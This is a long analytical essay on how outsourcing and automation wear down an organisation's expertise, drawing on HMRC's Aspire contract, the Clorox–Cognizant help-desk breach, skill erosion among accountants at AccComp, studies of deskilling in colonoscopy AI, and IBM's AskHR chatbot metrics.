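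In 2016, HMRC expected the whole programme to cost up to £700 million between 2014–15 and 2021–22, roughly what it paid for Aspire in a single year. This covered buying back equipment, staff, consultants and lawyers, and included a large allowance for optimism in the estimates. About £100 million was for moving data to new providers, which HMRC would have to pay for only if a separate programme failed. HMRC forecast savings of about £200 million a year by 2020–21, three-quarters of them from cutting out or reducing suppliers' overheads and profits. If these forecasts were right, leaving Aspire was worth the cost, which HMRC would recover after three or four years of full savings.

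### How early savings can turn into later costs

In a 2008 MIS Quarterly paper, Cha, Pingry and Thatcher developed an economic model of a problem like HMRC's. A domestic firm sends part of its IT work to a foreign supplier and keeps the rest. The model connects the firm's knowledge, its production costs (what it pays to do work itself) and its coordination costs (what it pays to deal with the supplier). The supplier has a lot of production knowledge because it works at a larger scale. The firm can try to obtain some of that knowledge through IT investments or contract terms.

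If enough knowledge flows back from the supplier, the firm's remaining work becomes cheaper and outsourcing saves money in both the short and the long term. If too little flows back, a short project may still save a lot, but a long one may produce heavy losses in its later stages. The losses come late because the firm gets the supplier's lower price at once and starts with everything its staff learned when they did the work themselves. Costs rise as that knowledge runs down. A firm that notices too late may be locked into a bad arrangement, although the model allows for recovery if the firm can draw on what the supplier has learned.

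An example shows how this can happen, though its numbers and equations are invented and only the general mechanism comes from the model. A firm has 100 IT jobs a year, and its knowledge starts at 100 points. At that level, each job costs £1,000 in-house, so doing them all in-house costs £100,000 a year. The firm gives 60 of the jobs to a supplier at £700 each, and spends another £100 on each explaining what it wants and checking the result. In-house and checking costs rise as knowledge falls, and would double if it fell to 50.

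Each year the firm forgets a fifth of what it knows and gains 0.2 points for each job its own staff do. With all 100 jobs, staff would gain 20 points and lose 20, so knowledge would stay the same. With 40 jobs they gain only 8, plus whatever they learn from the supplier:

Knowledge next year = 0.8 × knowledge this year + 8 + points learned from the supplier

Yearly cost = (40 × £1,000 + 60 × £100) × (100 ÷ knowledge) + 60 × £700

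The table compares a firm that learns nothing from its supplier with one that learns 9 points a year, for instance because its engineers review the supplier's work with the people who did it. Savings are relative to doing everything in-house.

| Year | Knowledge, learning nothing | Saving | Knowledge, learning 9 points a year | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | £12,000 | 100 | £12,000 |
| 2 | 88 | £5,700 | 97 | £10,600 |
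| 3 | 78 | −£700 | 95 | £9,400 |
| 4 | 71 | −£7,000 | 93 | £8,400 |
| 5 | 65 | −£13,200 | 91 | £7,500 |

After two years, the firm that learns nothing is £17,700 ahead, and a manager who reviewed the contract then would probably renew it. By the end of the fifth year, the firm is £3,200 behind. The firm that learns from its supplier is almost £48,000 ahead by then, and its savings eventually settle at about £3,900 a year.

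The first firm also can't easily go back. Its staff now know so little that taking all 100 jobs in-house in year six would cost £167,600, compared with £119,100 for staying with the supplier. Staff would relearn the work by doing it, but backsourcing would become cheaper than the supplier only in its fourth year. A manager with an annual budget might put it off indefinitely, and each year of waiting would make it harder to return.

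The result depends heavily on how fast the firm forgets. If it both forgot and learned at a quarter of the assumed speed, the losses would begin not in year three but in year ten, when many contracts would have ended. Cutting the supplier's price from £700 to £500 per job would delay the losses only to year five. The example also assumes that checking a supplier's work takes the same knowledge as doing it. A firm whose managers could specify and check work well without ever doing it would fare better. In related models, when a client learns little from its supplier, the cheapest choice may be to outsource everything or nothing, depending on how quickly the client loses the knowledge it needs for coordination.

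Like the firm in the example, HMRC lost control gradually, had trouble leaving its contract, and paid to rebuild its expertise. But its experience doesn't test the model, because there are no yearly figures for HMRC's knowledge or for the cost of equivalent in-house work, and much of its trouble came from contract terms. HMRC could also hire its supplier's experienced staff, an option the example leaves out. If the firm could do the same in year six, its knowledge might return to 100 almost at once, and it could skip most of the three expensive years.

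Some firms may learn how to outsource well by doing it. *Organizational Learning and Capabilities for Onshore and Offshore Business Process Outsourcing* (Whitaker, Mithas and Krishnan, 2010) used archival data on a broad range of US firms. It found that firms with experience of outsourcing IT within the country, and with better-documented processes and systems for coordinating work, were more likely to outsource business processes such as accounting as well. These firms could have learned to manage suppliers, or they could simply have favored outsourcing from the start. The study also doesn't show whether they could still do the work themselves. HMRC offers somewhat better evidence that a client can rebuild capability without ending a contract, since it took back system design while Capgemini was still running most of its IT.

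### Clorox and the outsourced service desk

Aspire was far larger than a help channel, but the dispute between Clorox, an American maker of bleach and other household goods, and the IT company Cognizant concerns an employee service desk. According to TechInformed, Cognizant ran the desk and supported the systems that control who can log in at Clorox from 2013 to 2023. In August 2023, hackers got into Clorox's network and disrupted its production and shipments, which left some products missing from shops. Clorox sued Cognizant in California in July 2025 for $380 million, including about $49 million for direct repair of the damage.

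Clorox alleges that hackers got into its network by calling the service desk and asking for passwords, as CPO Magazine's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for Alleged IT Help Desk Failures* reports. According to the complaint, a caller pretending to be an employee asked for a new password on August 11. The agent supplied one without checking the caller's identity and offered to stay on the line while the caller tried it. The same attacker made three such calls over two days, using each login to explore the network before asking for the next. The caller also said that multi-factor authentication, the second check after a password, wasn't working because of an old phone, which raised no suspicion either. One of the accounts belonged to a member of Clorox's IT security team, which gave the attacker wider access.

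Clorox says it had given Cognizant a simple procedure. Agents were to direct employees to a self-service tool called MyID or, if it was unavailable, ask for the caller's MyID number and manager's name. Clorox says the companies discussed this at a January 2023 meeting, and that Cognizant's notes from February marked the agents as "educated" on it. The complaint includes partial transcripts of three calls. In one, Carrier Management (2025) reports, the hacker says "I don't have a password, so I can't connect" and the agent agrees to provide one.

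The allegations about the recovery bear more directly on fallback knowledge. Clorox says it detected the attacker within three hours of the hackers deploying ransomware, which locks up data so that they can demand payment, and called on Cognizant straight away. It alleges that Cognizant then:

- was slow to shut down the compromised accounts and reinstall security tools
- said it could not restore certain databases, which another contractor later restored
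- failed to produce documentation for Clorox's applications that it was supposed to have
- sent staff who lacked the skills to support the applications and infrastructure, so that Clorox had to hire another company

Cognizant rejects the blame. It told Cybersecurity Dive that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed, and that it "did not manage cybersecurity for Clorox". It also called Clorox's own security system inept. Cognizant's description of its role bears on who was responsible for defending and restoring the network, but not on whether its agents verified the callers. The transcripts are strong evidence on that point if they are accurate, but they are partial and Clorox chose them.

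The case has not produced a finding on who was at fault. In the latest reported ruling, a California state judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit continue, without deciding whether the remaining claims were true (Atkins, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, March 2026).

The password resets are poor evidence of lost expertise, because asking for a manager's name takes no deep knowledge and Clorox's own agents could have made the same mistake. A chatbot might do better if its software required the identity check before every reset, so that no caller could talk it into skipping the step. If the language model could reset passwords without that requirement, a persuasive caller might get a reset from it too.

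If Clorox's account of the recovery is right, it had relied on Cognizant for knowledge of its own applications and found out during an emergency that Cognizant didn't have it either. If Cognizant is right that it had agreed only to run a help desk, Clorox had misunderstood who would restore its systems and had to find somebody in the middle of an attack. Either way, the companies hadn't established beforehand that the right people and documents were available. Another contractor did restore the databases, however, so the necessary skills existed on the open market. A contractor could probably learn enough about a standard database fairly quickly, but would need longer to learn why a particular firm had set up its applications in an unusual way.

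### What a supplier has that an assistant may lack

Like an outsourcing supplier, a chatbot saves the firm money immediately but leaves the firm's own experts with less practice. HMRC mistakenly relied on its suppliers' technical judgement, and a firm makes a very similar mistake if it checks its chatbot's answers only against the documents the chatbot used, because those documents may be wrong.

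The biggest difference between outsourcing and using an AI assistant is who learns. Capgemini's staff spent years on HMRC's old systems, and some later joined HMRC. Staff had also moved with the work when the Inland Revenue changed suppliers in 2004. Outsourcing took knowledge out of the department, but people still had it, and HMRC could find them and offer them jobs. If an assistant answers the questions for ten years, there may be no such group to hire from. The vendor's engineers know how the software works, but have no reason to know how the firm treats an unusual contract or which database upgrade went badly. The firm could rehire its own former experts, if they are willing and still remember. Otherwise it has to train new people, much as the firm in the example does during its three expensive years.

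If a firm keeps its assistant's records, it has every question employees asked, every answer they received and the documents behind each answer. A supplier may not document its work as fully, and Clorox says Cognizant couldn't produce documentation it was supposed to have. A new expert could learn a lot from the assistant's records, especially about what employees find confusing. But the records would also contain the assistant's errors, and employees rarely report whether an answer worked, so somebody who already knew the subject would have to sort the good answers from the bad.

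Firms can also prevent more of the loss with an assistant than with a supplier. In the example, the client that did well learned from work it no longer did itself. With an assistant, experts could answer a sample of questions before looking at its replies, or answer every question in the channel one day a month. This takes some staff time but needs no negotiation, whereas HMRC took three years to gain direct control of its subcontractors. A firm that introduces an assistant can also keep its experts, rather than transfer them to another employer, and check whether they can still do the work. Even staff who stay can lose a skill, though, as an accounting team discovered when it lost the software that had done one of its tasks.

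The loss is also easier to miss without a transfer. When an organization outsources, it signs a contract, staff change employers and, in a public body at least, auditors may ask what expertise remains. None of this may happen when a firm gradually comes to rely on an assistant. HMRC knew which company employed the people it needed, but a firm that has let its experts leave one at a time may not even have a list of what they knew.

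## An accounting team that could no longer do its task by hand

From 2008 to 2015, accountants at a Finnish firm let software handle one of their most complicated tasks. When the firm withdrew the software, experienced staff struggled to do the task themselves. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) uses the case to explain skill erosion, the gradual loss of an ability that people no longer practise because a system does the task.

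The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, had nearly 1,000 employees and did accounting for many outside clients. They found the problem by accident. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 employees about automation in general, and three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling with work the software used to do. The researchers went back to the people most affected, and also spoke to two managers at the software's vendor and an official of the national association of accounting firms. By September 2020 they had held 25 interviews with 16 people.

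### Two sets of figures for every machine

The task was fixed-asset accounting. When a company buys something that lasts for years, such as a machine or a building, its accountants spread the cost over those years as depreciation. In Finland, the rules for company accounts differ from the tax rules, so an accountant may need two depreciation figures for the same machine.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a client buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €20,000 a year in its accounts. In the first year it deducts only €15,000 for tax, and the other €5,000 is left "on the shelf" for later. The accountant has to report the shelved amount on the right tax forms, track it in later years, and do the same for every other asset the client owns. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, reports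 that the law and the tax office's guidelines offer very little practical advice on how to do this. Accountants, who are legally responsible for the reports, learn it mainly by experience. If they miss an adjustment, the gap between the two sets of figures can grow for years and become hard to trace.

AccComp's accountants did most of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a program that the 2023 paper calls FAMSyst. An accountant entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method. FAMSyst calculated both sets of figures, produced a report that looked just like the tax form, and explained items the tax office was likely to question. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. AccComp used it for seven years, or for more than a decade according to the earlier paper.

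The firm did take precautions. It made one accountant the "key user", who attended outside courses and taught colleagues about new rules. Users could also press F1 in FAMSyst to see how it had calculated a figure.

### How reliance led to skill erosion

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use a causal loop diagram to explain what went wrong. They start from a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix for a problem weakens the slower, more lasting solution. For instance, someone who is always tired can drink coffee instead of sleeping properly.

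At AccComp the problem was a burdensome task. Accountants who do it attentively become more skilled, and it gets easier, but this takes time. Software makes it easier at once. A firm can benefit from both, but two further loops favour the software:

1. Individual accountants come to trust a program that keeps working, and pay less attention to the task. Their skill declines, so the task would be harder without the program, and they rely on it more.
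2. The program saves time and the firm performs better. Managers see no reason to insist on training, so accountants pay even less attention.

The researchers divide this attention into being aware of the activity, maintaining competence and checking outputs. All three declined at AccComp. The accountants stopped following how FAMSyst calculated its figures and rarely pressed F1. Amy (all names are pseudonyms) often tuned out during internal training because the software would apply the new rules anyway. The accountants sent FAMSyst's reports to the tax office without checking them. When the tax office had questions, Mary copied the program's suggested explanations into her replies, much as an employee might forward a chatbot's answer.

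Each of these choices was fairly sensible at the time, because an accountant with other work to do gained little by studying a rule that the program already applied correctly.

The researchers also count it as erosion when people never develop a skill. Sue, who had 15 years at the firm and extensive experience with fixed assets, felt unsure how to do the task once the software was gone. Amy had joined around the time FAMSyst arrived and, according to the 2018 paper, had never done the task without it. Sue might have needed only a refresher course, but Amy needed to learn much of the task for the first time.

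### Why nobody noticed

FAMSyst worked so well that the accountants' loss of skill went unnoticed. Before 2008, they regularly dealt with the tax office about errors and unclear items in their reports, which tested what they knew. These exchanges almost stopped with FAMSyst. AccComp required only the key user to attend outside training, and nobody assessed the other accountants' skills. "All was well as long as we had FAMSyst in use," their team leader, John, recalled. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, called the system "too perfect" in an interview with Athow (2025), *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI...*.

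In 2015 AccComp's upper management decided to put all the company's accounting on one system, which had no special functions for fixed assets. The managers didn't realize how much FAMSyst did. The accountants asked for features to replace it but couldn't list everything they needed, because they didn't know everything it did either. One of them later recalled that the people planning the new system had left out some "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation.

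The key user, unhappy with the decision, left the firm soon afterwards. Some months after the change, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been allocating the differences. One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures. The firm had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's vendor, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports.

### How the team relearned the work

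The accountants could still open old client records in FAMSyst, so they compared its results with their own and tried to work out its method in Excel. They read the FAMSyst manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments. AccComp ran workshops on example cases and sent the accountants to courses at the Chamber of Commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. The team also wrote its own instructions for later use.

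By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, but the recovery took up a lot of their time. One accountant, who had previously done this work on the side, now spent most of her time on it and disliked the change.

AccComp could recover partly because much of the knowledge still existed elsewhere. The tax rules were public, the old records contained reliable answers to learn from, and the vendor's consultants knew the subject, which a chatbot's vendor usually wouldn't.

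AccComp later automated some of the repetitive work again, but this time the team leader would no longer be there to tell the accountants what was right or wrong each time. They were supposed to solve problems among themselves and escalate to the leader only as a last resort, so that more of them would have to know the answers.

### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence comes from one firm, and only four of the people interviewed had experienced the erosion themselves. They were recalling events from up to 12 years earlier, and nobody had tested their skills before, during or after the years with FAMSyst. They also wanted the automation back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the manual work was. The researchers showed their model to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who recognized the problem. This suggests that the problem isn't unique to AccComp, but it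 doesn't show how common it is.

A badly planned replacement could explain part of the trouble. Manual work takes longer even for a skilled accountant, who might also miss a step that everyone assumed the new system handled. The key user's departure made things worse. But poor planning doesn't explain why Sue was unsure how to do work she had long experience with. Poor planning and lost knowledge are also hard to separate completely, because better-informed accountants could have warned the planners about the missing function.

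FAMSyst was rule-based software, not a chatbot. It rarely made mistakes and did most of the task itself. Obvious mistakes by a chatbot may keep its users more alert, but plausible ones may not. The accountants were also both the software's users and the firm's experts, whereas in a help channel these are usually different people. Experts there may lose practice without ever using the chatbot, because colleagues stop asking them questions.

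People who use generative AI at work report mixed effects on their skills. *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation* draws on interviews with 38 knowledge workers in the Netherlands. Some felt less able to do tasks without AI, while others noticed little or no change, often because they used it selectively and critically. But the study recorded only how the workers saw their own skills, and they may have missed a decline, as AccComp's accountants did until they lost their software. Later evidence from customer support suggests that an AI tool can also teach its users.

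### A measured comparison: doctors who used AI on some days

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) had a measure of performance before and after the technology arrived, which the AccComp researchers lacked. They studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the large bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. A standard measure of the quality of these examinations is the adenoma detection rate, the share in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

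In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It was on only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

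Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The doctors may also have worked faster, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

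Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found before without it, though this difference could be due to chance. In randomized trials, such systems had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors' own detection had fallen by more than the AI added, or the later examinations differed in some other way. The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods, but these are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a modest change.

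Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such drop in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates below aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while still using it on other days | After AI was removed |
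|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found polyps more often after the AI was removed than before it arrived, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a small effect. Their patients in that phase were also older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, and the estimate doesn't adjust for this. For the experienced doctors, whose estimate also doesn't adjust for patient differences, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent Polish figure was 0.70, so the Norwegian results are evidence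 against a lasting loss that large.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary, and that it disappears once doctors stop using AI altogether. A third study, by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, makes this less certain. It followed 53 doctors for three years as they worked both with and without AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high initial detection rates kept improving in their examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. But over three years, doctors can improve for other reasons, which could hide a small loss.

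The evidence for skill erosion among endoscopists is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies, says in Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect.

If the Polish drop was real, it probably had more to do with attention than with forgetting. The doctors had between 8 and 39 years of experience and still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten much in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it, which resembles the complacency in the AccComp model. The drop is therefore weak evidence about what happens to people who haven't done a task for seven years.

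### When is a lost skill no loss?

People have always given up skills that technology made unnecessary. Few drivers of automatic cars regret being unable to change gear by hand, and keeping up a useless skill takes time that could go to learning a useful one. On this view, AccComp's mistake was to withdraw FAMSyst without a proper replacement, and the accountants had been right to rely on a program that gave them years of correct reports and more time for other tasks.

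John had some sympathy with this argument, even after what he called "excruciating times". He told the researchers that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that "automation is the way to go", and that manual fixed-asset work took a lot of time. But he also thought the return to manual work had made the team more competent, and said he could "never undervalue the importance of know-how". Neither paper reports how many hours FAMSyst saved or what the recovery cost, so we can't tell whether FAMSyst benefited AccComp overall.

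The argument works best when a tool is equally useful to experts and novices. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) presents an economic model that separates the benefit of an AI tool that doesn't depend on the worker's expertise from the benefit that grows with it. If most of the benefit doesn't depend on expertise, losing expertise does little harm while the tool works. FAMSyst was close to this, since its vendor's sales manager said people could use it with quite limited knowledge of the subject. If most of the benefit does depend on expertise, losing expertise also makes the tool less useful. A company's HR assistant is probably somewhere in between, because any employee can ask it about parental leave, but its answers depend on experts who keep the policy documents correct.

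Even at AccComp, the skill still mattered, because the accountants were legally responsible for the reports and someone who doesn't understand a calculation can't do much to check it. Penttinen adds that people often get their best insights from tedious, detailed work, so a firm that automates the details may not get the higher-level thinking it hoped for.

Firms also can't easily predict which skills they will need again. AccComp's accountants needed theirs because of a decision by their own upper management. Penttinen advises companies to consider how likely a tool is to become unavailable, and which changes in the law or in their own strategy could make an old skill necessary. His colleague Joona Ruissalo suggests regular workshops on unusual cases, training without automation, and audits in which employees must justify the system's outputs. AccComp already had training while it used FAMSyst,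 but it had no check on whether the accountants could still do the work.

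## IBM closes its HR phone line and email in favour of AskHR

In 2018 IBM closed its HR department's phone line and mailbox and told employees to use its assistant, AskHR. IBM was withdrawing the human alternative to its software, whereas AccComp got into trouble by withdrawing software that its staff relied on. Satisfaction with HR collapsed, then rose well above its old level. Almost everything public about the case comes from IBM, which sells the software behind AskHR, or from interviews with its executives. There is no known independent evaluation or first-hand account by an employee who had to use AskHR.

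### From thirty bots to one

In 2016 IBM gave its employees Watson Assistant, a product that let people who couldn't program build simple question-and-answer chatbots. In *The CHRO's guide to AI in HR*, Nickle LaMoreaux, who now heads HR at IBM, says HR alone had more than 30 of them by early 2017. IBM's *AskHR*, a 2026 account of the same events, puts the number at 25.

Some of the bots were popular. IBM's 2018 report *The business case for AI in HR* describes one for new employees that answered 700 questions a day. It suited people who didn't yet know which colleague to ask. Other bots were busy only at certain times of year, such as when employees chose their benefits. But each bot covered only one subject, so employees had to work out which one to use and start again elsewhere if it didn't cover their question.

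IBM therefore put the bots behind a single interface, AskHR, in 2017. Hardly anyone used it. Employees could still phone HR, email and get an answer within 24 hours, or walk down the hall to an HR partner, a member of the department who advised managers in person. LaMoreaux attributes the low use to habit. Employees may also have had good reason to avoid AskHR, since it could then give only prepared answers, while an HR partner could ask what they needed.

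### The overnight closure

In 2018, IBM's HR department shut its phone number and email address for all 350,000 employees overnight. It also ended HR partner support for the company's 21,000 first-line managers, as IBM's *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise* recounts. The department's budget was shrinking at the time, while new laws around the world gave it more to do.

AskHR could still pass a question to an HR specialist, and more senior managers kept other routes to HR for longer. According to IBM, AskHR became the single entry point for 85% of managers above the first line only between 2021 and 2024. A first-line manager with an awkward case could presumably ask their own boss to contact HR. IBM hasn't said how often this happened, or how many questions went to colleagues with no HR training.

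A firm can reasonably force the change, because keeping both routes means paying for both, and developers learn little from an assistant that few people use. But an open phone line can also alert the firm to problems with the assistant, since employees who keep calling may have found that it doesn't answer their questions. Once the line is closed, heavy use of the assistant no longer shows that anyone prefers it. IBM reports that 99% of its managers have adopted AskHR, but one would expect that whether its answers were good or bad. Closing the line also makes it harder for employees to check a doubtful answer.

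IBM now advises other companies to run a pilot and start with one small problem. It took roughly that approach with AskIT, its assistant for computer trouble. IBM's *AskIT* describes how the company set out in 2023 to transform IT support in 100 days, released a first version to 12,000 users and then expanded it gradually. AskIT now resolves 86% of issues without a person, and human support remains available for complex cases. So IBM later achieved heavy use of an assistant without imposing it on everyone overnight, though AskIT had the advantages of better technology by 2023 and employees who had spent five years getting used to AskHR.

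### A satisfaction score with two names

HR's satisfaction score was +19 before the closure, then fell to −35 and later reached +74. The direction is believable because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing fall. However, IBM's executives and the journalists who interviewed them disagree about what the numbers measure.

LaMoreaux calls the score a Net Promoter Score (NPS). To calculate an NPS, firms normally ask people how likely they are to recommend something, from 0 to 10, and subtract the percentage who answer 0 to 6 from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. HR would score −35 if, for example, 20% of employees answered 9 or 10 and 55% answered 0 to 6. A customer satisfaction score (CSAT) measures how satisfied people are, and firms often report it as the percentage who are satisfied, which can't be negative. *The CHRO of IBM reveals what went wrong* (Burleigh, 2024), a Fortune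 article based on an interview with LaMoreaux, uses both names. HRM Asia's *IBM CHRO* covers a conference speech LaMoreaux gave in 2025.

| Account | Before the closure | Low point | Latest score | Name of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMoreaux | +19 | −35 | +74 | NPS |
| HRM Asia | +19 | −35 | Not given | Employee NPS |
| IBM, 2026 | Not given | −35 | +74 | CSAT, from −100 to +100 |
| Burleigh | +19 | −35 | In the +80s | CSAT from 0 to +100 for the first score, NPS from −100 to +100 for the second, CSAT for the third |

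If Burleigh is right about the scales, the 54-point fall LaMoreaux describes comes from comparing two different measures. IBM more probably used one measure throughout, and somebody mixed up the names. IBM does not give the survey question or the number of people who answered it.

The 2018 and 2024 responses are also only roughly comparable. Employees who answered in 2018 had just lost a phone line and were probably comparing AskHR with it. By 2024, many employees had never had one. An employee can also be satisfied with a quick, clear answer about parental leave that later turns out to be wrong.

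### How satisfaction recovered

LaMoreaux writes that the score was only beginning to improve after eighteen months. Diane Gherson, who ran HR at the time of the closure, was more positive in a podcast interview with Green (2020), *How IBM is Reinventing HR with AI and People Analytics*. She said the chatbot had about 250,000 interactions a month and that "people love it".

IBM gives three reasons for the improvement. The first is that AskHR began to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A manager could ask it to move an employee to another team, and it would make the change in the HR system. IBM processes nearly 90,000 such transfers a year. Employment verification letters, which people need for mortgage applications, for example, used to take up to two days and now take about 30 seconds. An employee can see at once whether the letter has arrived, so these tasks are easier to get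 right and to trust than advice on an unusual case.

IBM also made it quicker to reach a live expert. It reorganized its specialists around the problems managers brought instead of HR's divisions. For instance, a manager who asks AskHR about a poorly performing employee may reach someone skilled at drawing up learning plans. LaMoreaux told Burleigh that people still handle cases of misconduct and low performance. By IBM's explanation, satisfaction with the chatbot rose partly because employees could get from it to a human more easily.

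Generative AI, the third reason IBM gives, came too late to explain most of the recovery. In July 2024, when the score was already in the +80s, LaMoreaux told Burleigh that "we are now moving our AskHR to generative AI".

IBM also simplified its HR policies, a change it doesn't list among its three reasons. The department adopted the rule "eliminate, simplify, automate", which required it to justify keeping a policy before anyone automated it. IBM merged more than 25 types of leave into one, scrapping a separate policy for employees competing in the Olympic Games. Employees with only one type of leave to understand will have fewer questions, and those questions would also be easier for a phone agent to answer.

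Because IBM made these changes over the same years, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the chatbot. In its 2018 report, IBM conceded that a company can never attribute a return strictly to an AI application, but it recommended control groups and before-and-after comparisons. IBM moved every employee on the same night, which left it without a control group. It could have closed the phone line in a few countries first and compared them with the rest.

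### The benefits pilot

IBM was more careful when considering generative AI for employee benefits questions. The benefits team wanted an assistant that could remember earlier parts of a conversation, which the scripted version could not do. Others worried about accuracy. LaMoreaux writes that "there is no gray area in benefits", because an answer is either right or wrong.

IBM ran a 90-day pilot inside HR and found that some questions were suitable only for the older, scripted system, while generative AI did better on others. It hasn't published the questions, the error rates or the number of testers, but an example shows how the division might arise. If an employee asks for the last day to enrol in a health plan, there is one correct date, and a script can return the sentence that the benefits team approved. A language model might return the same date, last year's date or the date for another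 country. If the employee instead explains that she is about to marry, has a child from an earlier relationship and may move abroad, no single scripted answer would fit, but a model can at least reply with a question about what she needs to know first.

Because the pilot took place within HR, the testers were better able than most employees to notice a wrong answer. A firm that had let its benefits specialists go would struggle to run such a test and might learn about errors only when an employee missed a deadline.

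### What 94% containment leaves out

IBM reports that AskHR handles 94% of enquiries itself and passes the other 6% to a person in HR. IBM gives different accounts of which enquiries the 94% covers. *Embracing the future of HR* applies the figure to all the questions employees asked in 2024, while IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* applies it to "common questions", which should be easier for AskHR to handle.

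It is also unclear whether the containment rate is a share of interactions or of conversations. IBM counts more than 11.5 million interactions in 2024 but about 2.1 million conversations a year, so an interaction is probably a single message or step. If 6% of interactions went to HR specialists, they would have received 690,000 a year, or about 2,800 per working day, compared with 126,000 a year, or about 500 per working day, if it was 6% of conversations.

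Even a well-defined rate counts only where an enquiry ended. Take 100 enquiries, with invented numbers:

- 80 employees get a correct answer from the assistant
- 7 get a wrong answer and believe it
- 4 give up
- 3 ask a colleague instead
- 6 reach HR

Containment is 94%, but the assistant helped only 80 people. If the firm made the button for reaching a person harder to find and three of the last six employees gave up, containment would rise to 97%, though the service would be worse. If the firm taught the assistant to recognize the seven questions it was getting wrong and pass them to HR, containment would fall to 87%, and seven more people could get a correct answer. A manager whose bonus depended on containment would have reason to prefer the first change.

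A firm has to have experts check a sample of contained answers to learn how many are right. IBM gives no accuracy figure in its public accounts of AskHR. It collects complaints and suggestions, and reports 55,100 pieces of feedback in 2024, about one for every 38 conversations. LaMoreaux's team studies the answers that employees mark with a thumbs down, which will mostly catch answers that are confusing or obviously wrong.

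IBM's other reported results have similar gaps. Support tickets have fallen by 75% since 2016, but some of that fall may have come from closing the phone line and mailbox, since employees who can't reach the desk can't raise a ticket there, even if the problem remains. HR's operating costs fell by 40% over four years, and IBM claims only that AskHR "helped contribute" to this. The budget was already shrinking before AskHR, and IBM gives that as a reason for adopting it. HR also had fewer people to serve, as IBM went from 350,000 employees at the time of the closure to 270,300 in its 2024 annual report.

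AskIT's figures are more persuasive in one respect, because employees' satisfaction rose by 11.6 points after its launch. But AskIT may not account for all of the fall in annual support calls and chats, which dropped from more than a million to fewer than 100,000 between 2021 and 2025. It launched partway through that period, and IBM also hired content specialists to rewrite help articles that employees had found hard to use, and began reminding people to restart or upgrade their computers before they broke down. IBM says in one place that AskIT resolves 86% of issues, but in another that it resolves 86% of "routine" ones.

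### When every question comes back

Containment also determines how badly an outage would affect the staff behind the assistant. If an HR desk receives 1,000 questions a day and each person can answer 40, the desk needs 25 people. Suppose the firm introduces an assistant that contains 94% of the questions. The remaining 60 are harder, and one person can answer only 20 a day, so the firm keeps three people and moves the other 22 to different work.

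Suppose the assistant fails one morning, and 5% of the questions it normally handles can't wait until the next day, such as one from an employee whose pay hasn't arrived.

| Questions in one day | Staff needed on a normal day | Staff needed during the outage |
|---|---|---|
| 60 hard questions | 3 | 3 |
| 47 routine but urgent questions | 0 | 1.2 |
| 893 routine questions that can wait | 0 | 22.3 |
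| Total | 3 | 26.5 |

The desk has three people for work that needs more than 26. But if the outage lasts a day, most employees can wait and ask the assistant their routine questions when it returns, so the desk could cope with five people and a quick way to pick out the urgent cases. Keeping two extra people is much cheaper than keeping 22, though on a normal day they will look idle to anyone trying to cut costs.

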